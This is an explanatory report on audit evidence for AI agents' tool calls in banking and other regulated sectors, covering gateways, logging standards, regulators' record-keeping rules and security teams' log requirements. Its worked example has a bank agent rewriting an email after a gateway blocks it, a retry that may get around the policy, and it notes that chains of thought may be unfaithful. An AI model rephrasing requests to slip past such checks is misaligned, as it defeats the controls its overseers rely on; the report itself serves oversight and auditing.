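# Audit Evidence for AI Agent Actions in Regulated Sectors

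## Agents, tool calls and the people who review them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out using other software, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. A bank can connect such an agent to its customer files, payment system and email. A reviewer may later have to establish what the agent did there, who allowed it and why. Audit evidence is the information the reviewer uses to reach those conclusions, and its value depends on its quantity, relevance and reliability. An employee who sends a wrong email can explain herself when questioned. For an agent, the bank has the records its systems stored at the time and whatever text the model generates when asked about the action later, and these differ greatly in their value as evidence.

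### From request to result

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally states the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for firms that build on its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the firm specifies which operations exist, and the model determines when to call them but never runs anything on its own.

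1. The model emits a structured request. It contains the name of the tool, the arguments (for an email: recipient, subject, text) and an identifier, which, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, serves to match the result to the request later. The program that runs the agent can write a log entry at this point, before anything has happened in the outside world.
2. A tool gateway, if the firm has one, checks the request. This is a software layer between the model and the tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* is a specification for one that intercepts every call and every response, enforces policy and writes an audit trail. The gateway's log entry can hold the decision and the rule behind it.
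3. The tool runs. The database returns its rows, or the mail server sends the message. These systems usually keep logs of their own, which may show no more than that a certain account connected and did something.
4. The result returns to the model, with a marker if the call failed. The program can log exactly what the model received. That is worth having, because the model sees only the result and never the workings of the tool. If the mail server wrongly reports success, the model has no other source.
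5. The model reads the result and either requests another call or stops.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, sets a common format for these messages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the program on the agent's side pass a tool's error messages to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and retry, and gives the example of a travel date that lies in the past. If a gateway reports a refused email through the same channel, the model treats the refusal much as it would treat a mistyped date, and the design encourages it to rewrite the request and try again. The protocol also has no session of its own, so a tool server cannot use the connection to identify calls that belong together. Unless someone adds a shared identifier, the server's log shows them as unrelated requests.

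Logging is voluntary under the standard. Model Context Protocol (2024) lists logging "for audit purposes" as something clients should do, and Model Context Protocol (2025) repeats the advice, so a client that keeps no log still conforms. Servers, by contrast, *must* validate their inputs and control access. The documentation for the protocol's Python toolkit warns that the July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature without replacing it. The toolkit emits traces, which are timed entries for each request, but the firm has to collect and keep them.

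Some tool calls do not pass through the firm's gateway. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the firm's program sees it. The firm receives a description of what ran and what came back. That description may be accurate, but it comes from the vendor, and the firm had no chance to refuse the call.

Where a gateway is possible, the delay it adds is a weak reason to leave it out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a gateway that allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a human, compared with one to thirty seconds for a typical model response. The gateway comes from the same group of researchers, so an independent measurement would be useful. The figure also excludes the time a held call spends waiting for a person, which in a bank could easily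 be the longer delay.

### One email

Nian and colleagues base their argument on a case in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email containing information it should not have disclosed. The example below sets the same case in a bank.

A loan officer asks the bank's agent to answer an outside broker's query about a mortgage application. The agent reads the customer's file and drafts an email. The gateway blocks it because the draft contains an account number. The agent removes the number but keeps a summary of the customer's income and debts, then calls the email tool again. The gateway holds this call for an employee's approval. She approves it, and the email goes out. The next day the bank learns that the customer had dropped the broker a month earlier, so he should not have received any of the information.

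The mail server's log for that afternoon shows one message, sent without error, and the database log shows that an authorized account read one customer file. Only the gateway and the program that runs the agent could have recorded the blocked draft. Without that draft, as Nian and colleagues point out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around a policy. Even with both drafts, the auditor cannot be sure why the account number was removed, because a careful employee would have removed it after the refusal, and so would someone who only wanted to get past the filter.

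The gateway's rule also worked as written. A program can check a text for account numbers, but this email did not contain the facts needed to determine whether the broker was still entitled to the customer's financial information.

### Two meanings of SOC, three kinds of reviewer

A request for a bank's "SOC evidence" can mean two unrelated things. In security, a SOC is a security operations centre. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research company, defines it as an organisation's focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. In accounting, SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, a page from the American professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs), describes a suite of services in which accountants give assurance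 about a company's controls, chiefly so that customers can judge the risk of outsourcing to it.

The best known of these services produces a SOC 2 report on a service provider. An outside CPA firm must carry out the audit, and a type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at one point in time, according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*. A type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, according to a written statement by outside witnesses on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, hosted on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). An agent vendor can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if nobody in the bank's security operations centre has looked at yesterday's alerts.

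The analyst in that centre is the reviewer with the least time. Software raises alerts continuously, and a junior ("tier 1") analyst decides whether each one is harmless or needs escalation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. An analyst has only minutes for most alerts, but the exact time is less certain than the literature makes it sound. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical window of one to five minutes but did not measure it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of such centres, assumes ten minutes of work for a low-severity alert, with two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. These figures come from practitioners' experience, because industry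 statistics mostly record elapsed time rather than effort.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) best shows how this affects evidence. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre during fourteen months of fieldwork and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. The human analyst still had to close each ticket and answer for the decision. Even an accurate agent was useless if checking its draft took longer than doing the work by hand. So the researchers had it lay out evidence the way an analyst would, and later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they had turned to it. The study covers one site, with voluntary use by experienced staff, and its agent could only read data. That agent also helped analysts investigate, whereas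 the bank's email agent would be the one under investigation. The reviewer is under the same pressure in both cases, and will not use evidence that takes an hour to check.

The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive who answers for the firm's security controls, and MITRE notes that security operations centres most commonly sit under either the CISO or the chief information officer. The CISO has to show that the block on account numbers works every time, that approvals come before emails are sent, and that both controls still held in the month when the vendor replaced the model. A thorough record of one email is little evidence of this, and a three-week gap in the gateway's log would seriously weaken her case.

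The outside auditor or supervisory examiner arrives months later and does not know the firm's systems. They cannot read every tool call, so they usually pick a sample and ask the firm for the request, policy decision, approval and result behind each item. The records the firm must have kept depend on legal duties that differ by sector. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because firms carry them out in different ways and rarely publish the results. This is one reason the firm's own audit team cannot replace an outside reviewer. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee a reliable audit either. The AICPA states on its page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor in the SOC business, and that it will act against members who did not audit to professional standards.

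### Accountability, auditability, auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people in this field often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against policy and identifying who was responsible. If a bank's gateway never stored approvals, auditors can't determine whether the system complied, however much auditing the bank commissions.

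This last possibility can be stated precisely. Suppose the bank's rule is that an email with customer data may leave only after prior approval. Checking the records against this rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the records are not enough to decide. Nian and colleagues show that if one required field is missing throughout, the result is the third outcome, however many events the firm has logged. Their analysis covers only rules that a machine can check. It does not cover a rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", which is much closer to what went wrong with the broker.

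Monitoring and debugging use some of the same data as auditing, but for different purposes. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs so that someone can intervene, and debugging means finding out why it malfunctioned so that an engineer can repair it. Both serve insiders who have no particular reason to doubt their own logs, and an engineer can reasonably delete those logs once the fault is fixed. An auditor needs the records to be kept after the repair, and needs a reason to believe them beyond the engineer's word. Nian and colleagues make the same point about dashboards, noting that one can display every prompt and tool name but still omit who approved a call and on whose behalf the agent made it.

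Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. By that definition, the bank could pass an audit of its email agent without anyone understanding the model. Verma and colleagues do, however, list explainability among the things that make an audit more effective.

### Stated reasoning and internal readings

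Stated reasoning is the text in which a model gives its reasons, either before it acts (researchers call this a chain of thought) or when someone asks afterwards. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built alternates between such text and tool calls, so its log contains a running commentary. Zhao and colleagues go further and treat the commentary as the audit trail. They argue that a risk label alone gives the analyst nothing to verify, so they trained models to justify each label in three to five short points. To make the training examples, they had a model write ten to fifteen steps explaining the classification of an alert, then used a mathematical measure to keep the steps that contributed most to the label. The resulting explanations are quick to read and easy to compare with the logs. However, an explanation can be brief and sensible but still lack faithfulness, which means that it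 doesn't report what drove the model's output.

Researchers with access to a language model can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of relying on the text it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from those numbers, such as "a tool is needed here". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features out of many, which people or another language model then try to label. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a study by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, combines the two methods. It takes activations from just before each step of an agent, converts them into features, and uses one probe to estimate whether the step requires a tool and another to estimate whether the coming action carries low, medium or high risk. A bank could use these estimates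 to stop an email before the agent sends it, whereas a log entry records the email only afterwards. A bank that rents its model through a vendor's interface would usually not receive the activations.

### What a reviewer would ask

Nian and colleagues reduce an audit to what happened, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list is longer for the broker's email because it also has to cover the law and the model's peculiarities.

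- What did the law and the bank's supervisors oblige it to record?
- What would an analyst have needed on the screen to act in time, and what can the CISO show about all the other emails?
- What exactly did the agent do, in what order, with which arguments and results, the blocked attempt included?
- On whose behalf did it act, which rule let the second draft through, and what did the approver see when she approved?
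- Could anyone have altered or deleted part of the record since?
- What reasons did the model give for changing the text, and did those reasons drive the change?
- What could a measurement of the model's activations have indicated before the email went out?
- Would an auditor accept that measurement as evidence alongside the rest?

Researchers disagree about how much the questions about the model's internals matter. Nian and colleagues take the action as the unit of audit, leave out "every latent model state", and regard interpretability as largely a matter of recording each action in enough detail. Tatsat and Shater rate the audit value of logs as low and that of their own method as high, in their own judgement, not by measurement. Their comparison focuses on warning before an action, so logs were bound to rate poorly. A complete gateway log would show whether the approval came before the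 email, which a probe score could not show.

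## What the rules of regulated sectors require to be recorded

Legislators and regulators wrote the main record-keeping rules for banks, hospitals, drug makers and power grids with people and conventional software in mind, and none of those rules mentions AI agents. The rules still cover an agent's actions because they apply to messages, transactions and computer systems regardless of what initiated them. The texts that discuss agents by name are mostly supervisory guidance from the past year, and their publishers usually state that the guidance creates no new duties. Firms must therefore follow rules that are awkward to apply to agents, while the guidance that suits agents better is not directly enforceable.

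### Binding rules in finance

In the United States, a bank's brokerage arm must follow Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Broker-dealers have to keep the business communications they send and receive for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and certain ledgers and transaction records for six. If they store these records electronically, they must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion from which they could re-create the original. The trail must include the identity of the individual who made a change, "if applicable", which leaves unclear what to enter when an AI agent made it.

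If the brokerage arm had sent the email about the mortgage customer, Rule 17a-4 would clearly cover the sent message. The blocked draft is a harder case because nobody sent it, and it is debatable whether text passing between a model and a gateway is a communication. *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister, interprets the brokerage industry's regulator as suggesting that existing record-keeping rules *may* apply to generative AI, which leaves the question open.

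New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, covers firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Section 500.06 requires them to have systems that can reconstruct material financial transactions and to keep those records for five years. It also requires audit trails designed to detect and respond to cyber events that could cause material harm, which firms must keep for three years. The scope of both duties depends on the firm's own risk assessment. The five-year duty doesn't apply to the broker's email because the email moved no money. The three-year duty applies to it only if the firm treats the agent's logs as part of its system for detecting attacks.

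The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. The act requires firms to record incidents affecting their information technology. A technical standard that the European Commission adopted in 2024 also requires them to log access and identity management, changes to systems, system operations and network traffic. Firms must protect these logs from tampering and detect when logging fails. An agent's database query fits fairly clearly within these categories. But each firm chooses how much detail to log and how long to keep it, so two banks could both comply while only one keeps the text of a refused email.

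The financial rules are least clear about records like that refused email. They concentrate on messages that left the firm, money that moved and people who logged in.

### Hospitals, drug makers and the grid

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data (45 CFR 164.312(b)). This includes an agent opening a patient's file. The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log showing only that a service account read the file might pass, even though it wouldn't identify the clinician who gave the agent its task. HIPAA also sets a six-year retention period for the documentation that its security rule requires. It is less clear whether raw system logs count as documentation, so a cautious hospital will want legal advice before deleting them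 sooner.

Drug makers and clinical trial sponsors face a more specific rule. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a record and a company keeps it electronically, 21 CFR 11.10(e) calls for a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of the "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete it. A change must not hide the earlier value, so if an agent corrects a dosage in trial data, the old dosage must remain visible. The trail must be kept as long as the record. The FDA wrote the rule in the 1990s, when it did not have to consider whether the "operator" is the agent or the employee who started it. In 2003, the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, though its other record-keeping rules continued to apply.

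CIP-007, a reliability standard for the North American power grid, requires operators to log successful and failed logins and detected malicious code on covered systems. They must keep these logs for at least 90 days at the more important sites. The requirement is relevant to an agent only when it runs on such a system or logs into one. Even then, the log would show the agent's login but not the commands it issued afterwards.

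### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only binding text covered here that sets logging duties specifically for AI systems, and these duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits and health services, and safety components in electricity supply. The act doesn't use the term "AI agent", but an agent that does one of these jobs is a high-risk system.

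Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so it specifies none for a lender's agent.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The phrase "under its control" matters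 when a vendor runs some tools on its own servers, because the vendor may then hold part of the log and the bank the rest.

None of these duties apply yet. The EU has deferred those for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Even then, they would probably not cover the loan officer's email agent, since it answers correspondence and does not score applicants. The agent would probably be high-risk if the bank let it recommend whether to grant the mortgage.

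### Guidance for American banks

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing the risk of relying on models, was the standard American text on models in banking for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew it in April 2026. Its replacement, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so neither letter is a current standard for a bank's AI agents.

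The exclusion makes some sense because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits that definition, but an agent that writes to a broker doesn't fit it well. The guidance leaves a bank to work out suitable controls for excluded tools from its existing risk management. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even for the models it covers, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.

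According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised a request for information on how banks manage the risks of AI, including agents. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced the framework, uses the federal government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) lists sixteen components, including "Documentation & Auditability".

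The framework comes closer than any of the older rules to what someone investigating an agent needs. As National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) summarises it, banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, along with ways to suspend a system and reverse its actions. But the wording leaves a bank room to decide that a single email, such as the one to the broker, is not significant. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the language is largely permissive, with steps a bank "may" take or "could" consider.

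Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners are to weigh when they judge how risky a use is: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance. Technical sophistication counts for less, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The email agent handles sensitive data, and its actions are hard to reverse because a disclosure can't be undone once the broker has read the email. Human approval lowers the risk, but Steptoe adds that examiners may ask whether the person had enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The employee who approved the email did not know that the customer had dropped the broker,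 so an examiner could reasonably give her approval little weight.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and to fit their work to the bank's size and to how material its use of AI is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks need not assess themselves against the OCC's framework.

Examiners' questions may have more practical effect than the text of the rules, because a bank that can't answer them has a problem in the examination even if it has broken no logging rule. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that the OCC and Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking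 watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that by October examiners were asking more specifically how banks monitor and approve agents' actions and whether they can clearly track and audit agents' decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies did not confirm them, but they are plausible because the same concerns appeared in the OCC's framework a few weeks later.

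More guidance is likely. Steptoe reports that the association of state bank supervisors published its own AI framework for examiners in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is also reconsidering how it examines banks' technology, and it acknowledges in its request for comments that agentic AI is part of the changing threats.

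### Securities firms and the United Kingdom

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American broker-dealers, suggests in its 2026 annual oversight report that monitoring generative AI may include keeping logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and tracking which model version a firm used and when (FINRA, 2025). If the vendor replaces the model between the action and the audit, an auditor without a record of the version can't tell whether a test run today uses the model that took the action.

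In a separate part of the report, FINRA warns that agents' complicated multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It says firms may wish to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, how to monitor its access to systems and where to put a human in the loop. It doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep the records. For logs in general, it lists as an effective practice retaining data from a broad set of sources, according to compliance requirements, business needs and the type of data.

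The report explicitly creates no new requirements. FINRA found that its member firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so its advice on agents addresses a practice that was still uncommon among them. FINRA discussed the subject again in January 2026 and, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), reiterated that firms remain responsible for supervising AI-driven activity even when the tool is highly autonomous.

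SEC examiners will check whether firms' use of AI matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). A firm that claims "a person approves every message our AI sends" therefore needs approval records to support the claim, even though the priorities create no logging duty.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts twenty short case studies and confirms that the practices are relevant to agentic AI. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the publication creates no new regulatory expectations. The most relevant finding concerns firms with no formal process for testing, challenging and approving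 uses of AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that this left gaps in auditability and documentation. Even a perfect gateway log would not fill such a gap, because it starts when the agent starts and cannot show who decided to give the agent access to customer files.

The FCA says incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, and it intends to work on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The blocked draft was a near miss, and a firm that discards records of refused calls would have trouble reporting one. In separate guidance on agentic products, the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible whether they built the system or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic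 AI expectations for UK firms*.

### Contracts, certificates and voluntary standards

Some logging duties come from contracts. The payment card networks require merchants, banks and processors that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Its Requirement 10, which is more precise than most of the laws, requires a firm to log each individual's access to card data, every action by an administrator and invalid access attempts. Every entry must contain the user's identity, the type of event, the date and time, whether it succeeded, where it originated and which data or system it affected. The firm must keep the log for twelve months, with the latest three immediately available. An agent's tool call can supply all of these fields, but if several agents share one service account, an auditor can't determine from the identity field which agent acted.

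A SOC 2 report is based on criteria published by the AICPA. The access criteria cover whether the service provider authorises users, limits what they can reach and removes access they no longer need. The monitoring criteria cover whether it watches for anomalies and evaluates possible security events. None of the criteria set a retention period or list the fields a log should contain. The auditor tests the controls that the provider has described, so an agent vendor that describes its controls vaguely may face an easy test.

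IBM's *Building trustworthy AI agents for compliance* gives the hypothetical example of a SOC 2 auditor who asks who authorised an agent's decision to reverse a software release two months earlier, and what the rationale was. IBM also warns that auditors may ask for explanations up to twelve months later, when the model may no longer exist. Logs kept only for the AI Act's minimum of six months would be gone by then. IBM's inference that an agent must show that it applies the same logic to similar cases is less well supported, because SOC 2 concerns controls and the bank can choose which component serves as the control. It is much easier to show that a gateway blocks every email containing an account number than to show that the model behind it behaves consistently.

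The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and firms can be certified against it. One of its controls requires firms to decide when event logging should be enabled, which must at least include whenever the AI system is in use. ISO/IEC 24970, which deals specifically with logging by AI systems, went out for comment as a draft in 2025. Neither standard binds a firm unless a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it.

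US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many private firms use it voluntarily. An audit record under it contains what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome and the identity of those involved. In 2025 NIST began adapting the catalogue to single agents and groups of agents, and in February 2026 it published a concept paper on how firms might identify and authorise agents. The US Treasury has released a version of NIST's AI risk framework for financial firms, which Taft says came from a public-private partnership. In December 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners issued principles for AI in industrial control systems. The principles are not binding, but they cover agents and are probably more useful than the 90-day login rule to a grid operator designing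 an agent's safeguards.

### The duties side by side

| Text | Force and date | Who keeps records | What they record | How long | Names agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Law, in force | US broker-dealers | Business communications, transactions, changes to stored records | Mostly 3 or 6 years | No |
| 23 NYCRR 500.06 | Law, in force | Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator | Material transactions; audit trails for cyber events | 5 years; 3 years | No |
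| DORA and its 2024 technical standard | Law, since January 2025 | EU financial firms | Access, system changes, operations, network traffic, incidents | Firm sets the period for logs | No |
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Law, in force | US health providers, insurers, contractors | Activity in systems with patient data | 6 years for documentation; unclear for raw logs | No |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Law, in force, with some enforcement discretion | Companies keeping FDA-required records electronically | Creation, change and deletion of records | As long as the record itself | No |
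| CIP-007 | Binding standard, in force | North American grid operators | Logins, failed access, malicious code | 90 days at more important sites | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 26(6) | Law; duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatically recorded events | At least 6 months | No |
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | Guidance, since April 2026 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Model inventory, validation, documentation | Not prescribed | Only to exclude them |
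| Examiner framework (OCC) | Guidance, since November 2026 | US national banks, without obligation | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | Not prescribed | Yes |
| 2026 oversight report (FINRA) | Guidance, since December 2025 | US broker-dealers, without obligation | Prompts, outputs, model versions, agents' actions | Not prescribed | Yes |
| FCA good-practice publication | Guidance, since October 2026 | UK financial firms, without new obligation | Testing, approval and governance of AI uses | Not prescribed | Yes |
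| PCI DSS Requirement 10 | Contract, in force | Firms handling card data | Access to card data, administrators' actions, failed access | 12 months | No |
| SOC 2 criteria | Attestation, usually at customers' request | Service providers | Evidence that access and monitoring controls worked | Not prescribed | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, since 2023 | Organisations seeking certification | Event logs, at least during use | Organisation decides | No |
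| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for most firms | Organisations that adopt it | Event, time, place, source, outcome, identity | Organisation decides | Not in the general logging controls |

For a firm under several of these regimes, it is usually simplest to keep everything for the longest period that applies. But a full log of prompts and results also contains a lot of customer data, so keeping it that long can conflict with data protection law. The AI Act allows for this by making its six-month minimum subject to other law, particularly data protection law.

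### Actions, reasons and internal states

People in this field often claim that regulators ask for traceable actions and sometimes for reasons, but never for a model's internal state. They are right about the actions and reasons. Every text in the table except SR 26-2 and the FCA's publication is mainly about events or actions, and the FCA also criticizes gaps in auditability.

Fewer rules require reasons, and those that do are usually meant to benefit the person affected. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate reasons. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In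 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result, in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. A plausible explanation written afterwards would not meet that standard if the system had worked differently.

No binding law on record-keeping requires a model's internal states to be recorded, but two provisions of the AI Act come close. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, and mentions "interpretation tools" as something to take into account. A probe might be such a tool, but so might a chart of which inputs mattered most. The act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it. This power covers inspection of the model's developer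 and does not require banks to store activations.

The guidance contains clearer exceptions. The Federal Reserve mentions "interpretability measures" as an optional way to check whether a model's design is sound, but the document that mentions them excludes agents. The OCC's examiners may consider explainability, but National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this factor as the ability to explain *or trace* outputs, which a good action record could satisfy without any look inside the model. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and cares more that consumers understand what the AI does and what they can do when it goes wrong.

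NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile, a voluntary companion to its AI risk framework, comes closest to contradicting the claim. It suggests that organisations apply and document explainability techniques, such as analysing embeddings, the numerical form in which a model represents text, and gradient-based attributions, which estimate how much each input affected an output. Both require access to the model's internal numbers, so the claim that "none asks" is too strong if it includes voluntary guidance. But the suggestion is about assessing a model, and a firm could follow it with one study before deployment, without taking a reading at every tool call.

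A large American bank that takes such readings anyway could find that SR 26-2's guidance on validation and monitoring covers its probe but not the agent the probe monitors. A probe that scores the risk of an agent's next step, like the one Tatsat and Shater built at Barclays, is a statistical method that turns data into a quantitative estimate. It generates no text and takes no action, so a probe fed by a sparse autoencoder plausibly meets the agencies' definition of a model.

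## What security operations and CISOs ask for

The legal texts leave firms to decide most of what an agent's log should contain, and people who work in security have begun to publish their own views. They largely agree on how to record an action but disagree on whether to record the model's reasoning as well. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 give some idea of which records investigators need.

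### Three published lists

Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, writes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a security team should be able to establish who an agent is, what it may currently do, why a specific action was allowed, what it read before acting, and whether the team can stop it and reconstruct what happened. Goli lists records for each question. For identity, these are a unique identifier, a named owner, an approval and a list of the credentials the agent uses.

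TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists nine fields to record: user or agent ID, model version and settings, timestamps, input, model reasoning, resources accessed, output, additional actions, and status. Tool calls come under "additional actions", which suggests that the list was originally designed for chatbots. The article also recommends logs that nobody can alter and investigators can search.

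Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, describes in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) how the company's security team decides whether to approve an agent. He wants to know what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the security team can see its actions. He also lists what Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send to a customer's security information and event management system (SIEM), which analysts use to search logs and receive alerts.

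| Record | Goli | TechTarget | Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's own identity, owner, credentials | User or agent ID | User identity, with agent and user actions distinguishable |
| Authority | Permissions in force at the time, decision, policy version, approval | Guardrails, policy enforcement, human intervention | Limits on each tool and action |
| What the agent read | Source, time of retrieval, influence on the decision | User's input, resources accessed | Prompt content |
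| Tool call | Linked to task, decision and data | Included under "additional actions" | Tool, server, parameters, duration |
| Outcome | Final actions | Output, success or failure | Success or failure |
| Model version | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Model's reasoning | Must not decide authorisation | Separate field | Read afterwards to explain a surprise |

Clinton's list describes a product that his employer sells, so it is weak evidence of what buyers need. He does disclose that Cowork's activity doesn't currently appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs or compliance interface. A bank could therefore give its analysts a good live feed but have nothing to show an auditor a year later, unless it stored the feed itself.

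Goli's list is the most useful for the broker's email because it asks for the authorisation record to include the inputs to the decision. Those inputs would have shown that nobody checked whether the broker still acted for the customer. Records based on the other two lists would mainly show that a person had approved the email.

### Whether the model's reasoning belongs in the file

TechTarget's "model reasoning" field is ambiguous. TechTarget says it should explain how the model reached a decision, including the data, rules and outside sources behind it. One firm could get most of that from its gateway and document store, without using the model's own explanation. Another could paste in the model's chain of thought. Both would have followed the advice, but an auditor would have to treat the two entries very differently.

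Goli wants firms to have a separate policy layer decide whether to allow an action and record that decision, rather than leave the decision to the model's reasoning. This seems right, because a model writing "the customer has agreed to this" is not evidence that the customer agreed.

But Goli also wants a record of whether a document or message influenced the agent's decision. An ordinary log can show that the agent read the broker's message before drafting the email, but not whether the message changed the draft. To find that out, an investigator would have to rely on the model's explanation or rerun the task without the message. So Goli keeps reasoning out of the authorisation record, but answering this question, another of the five, requires either something like that reasoning or a rerun.

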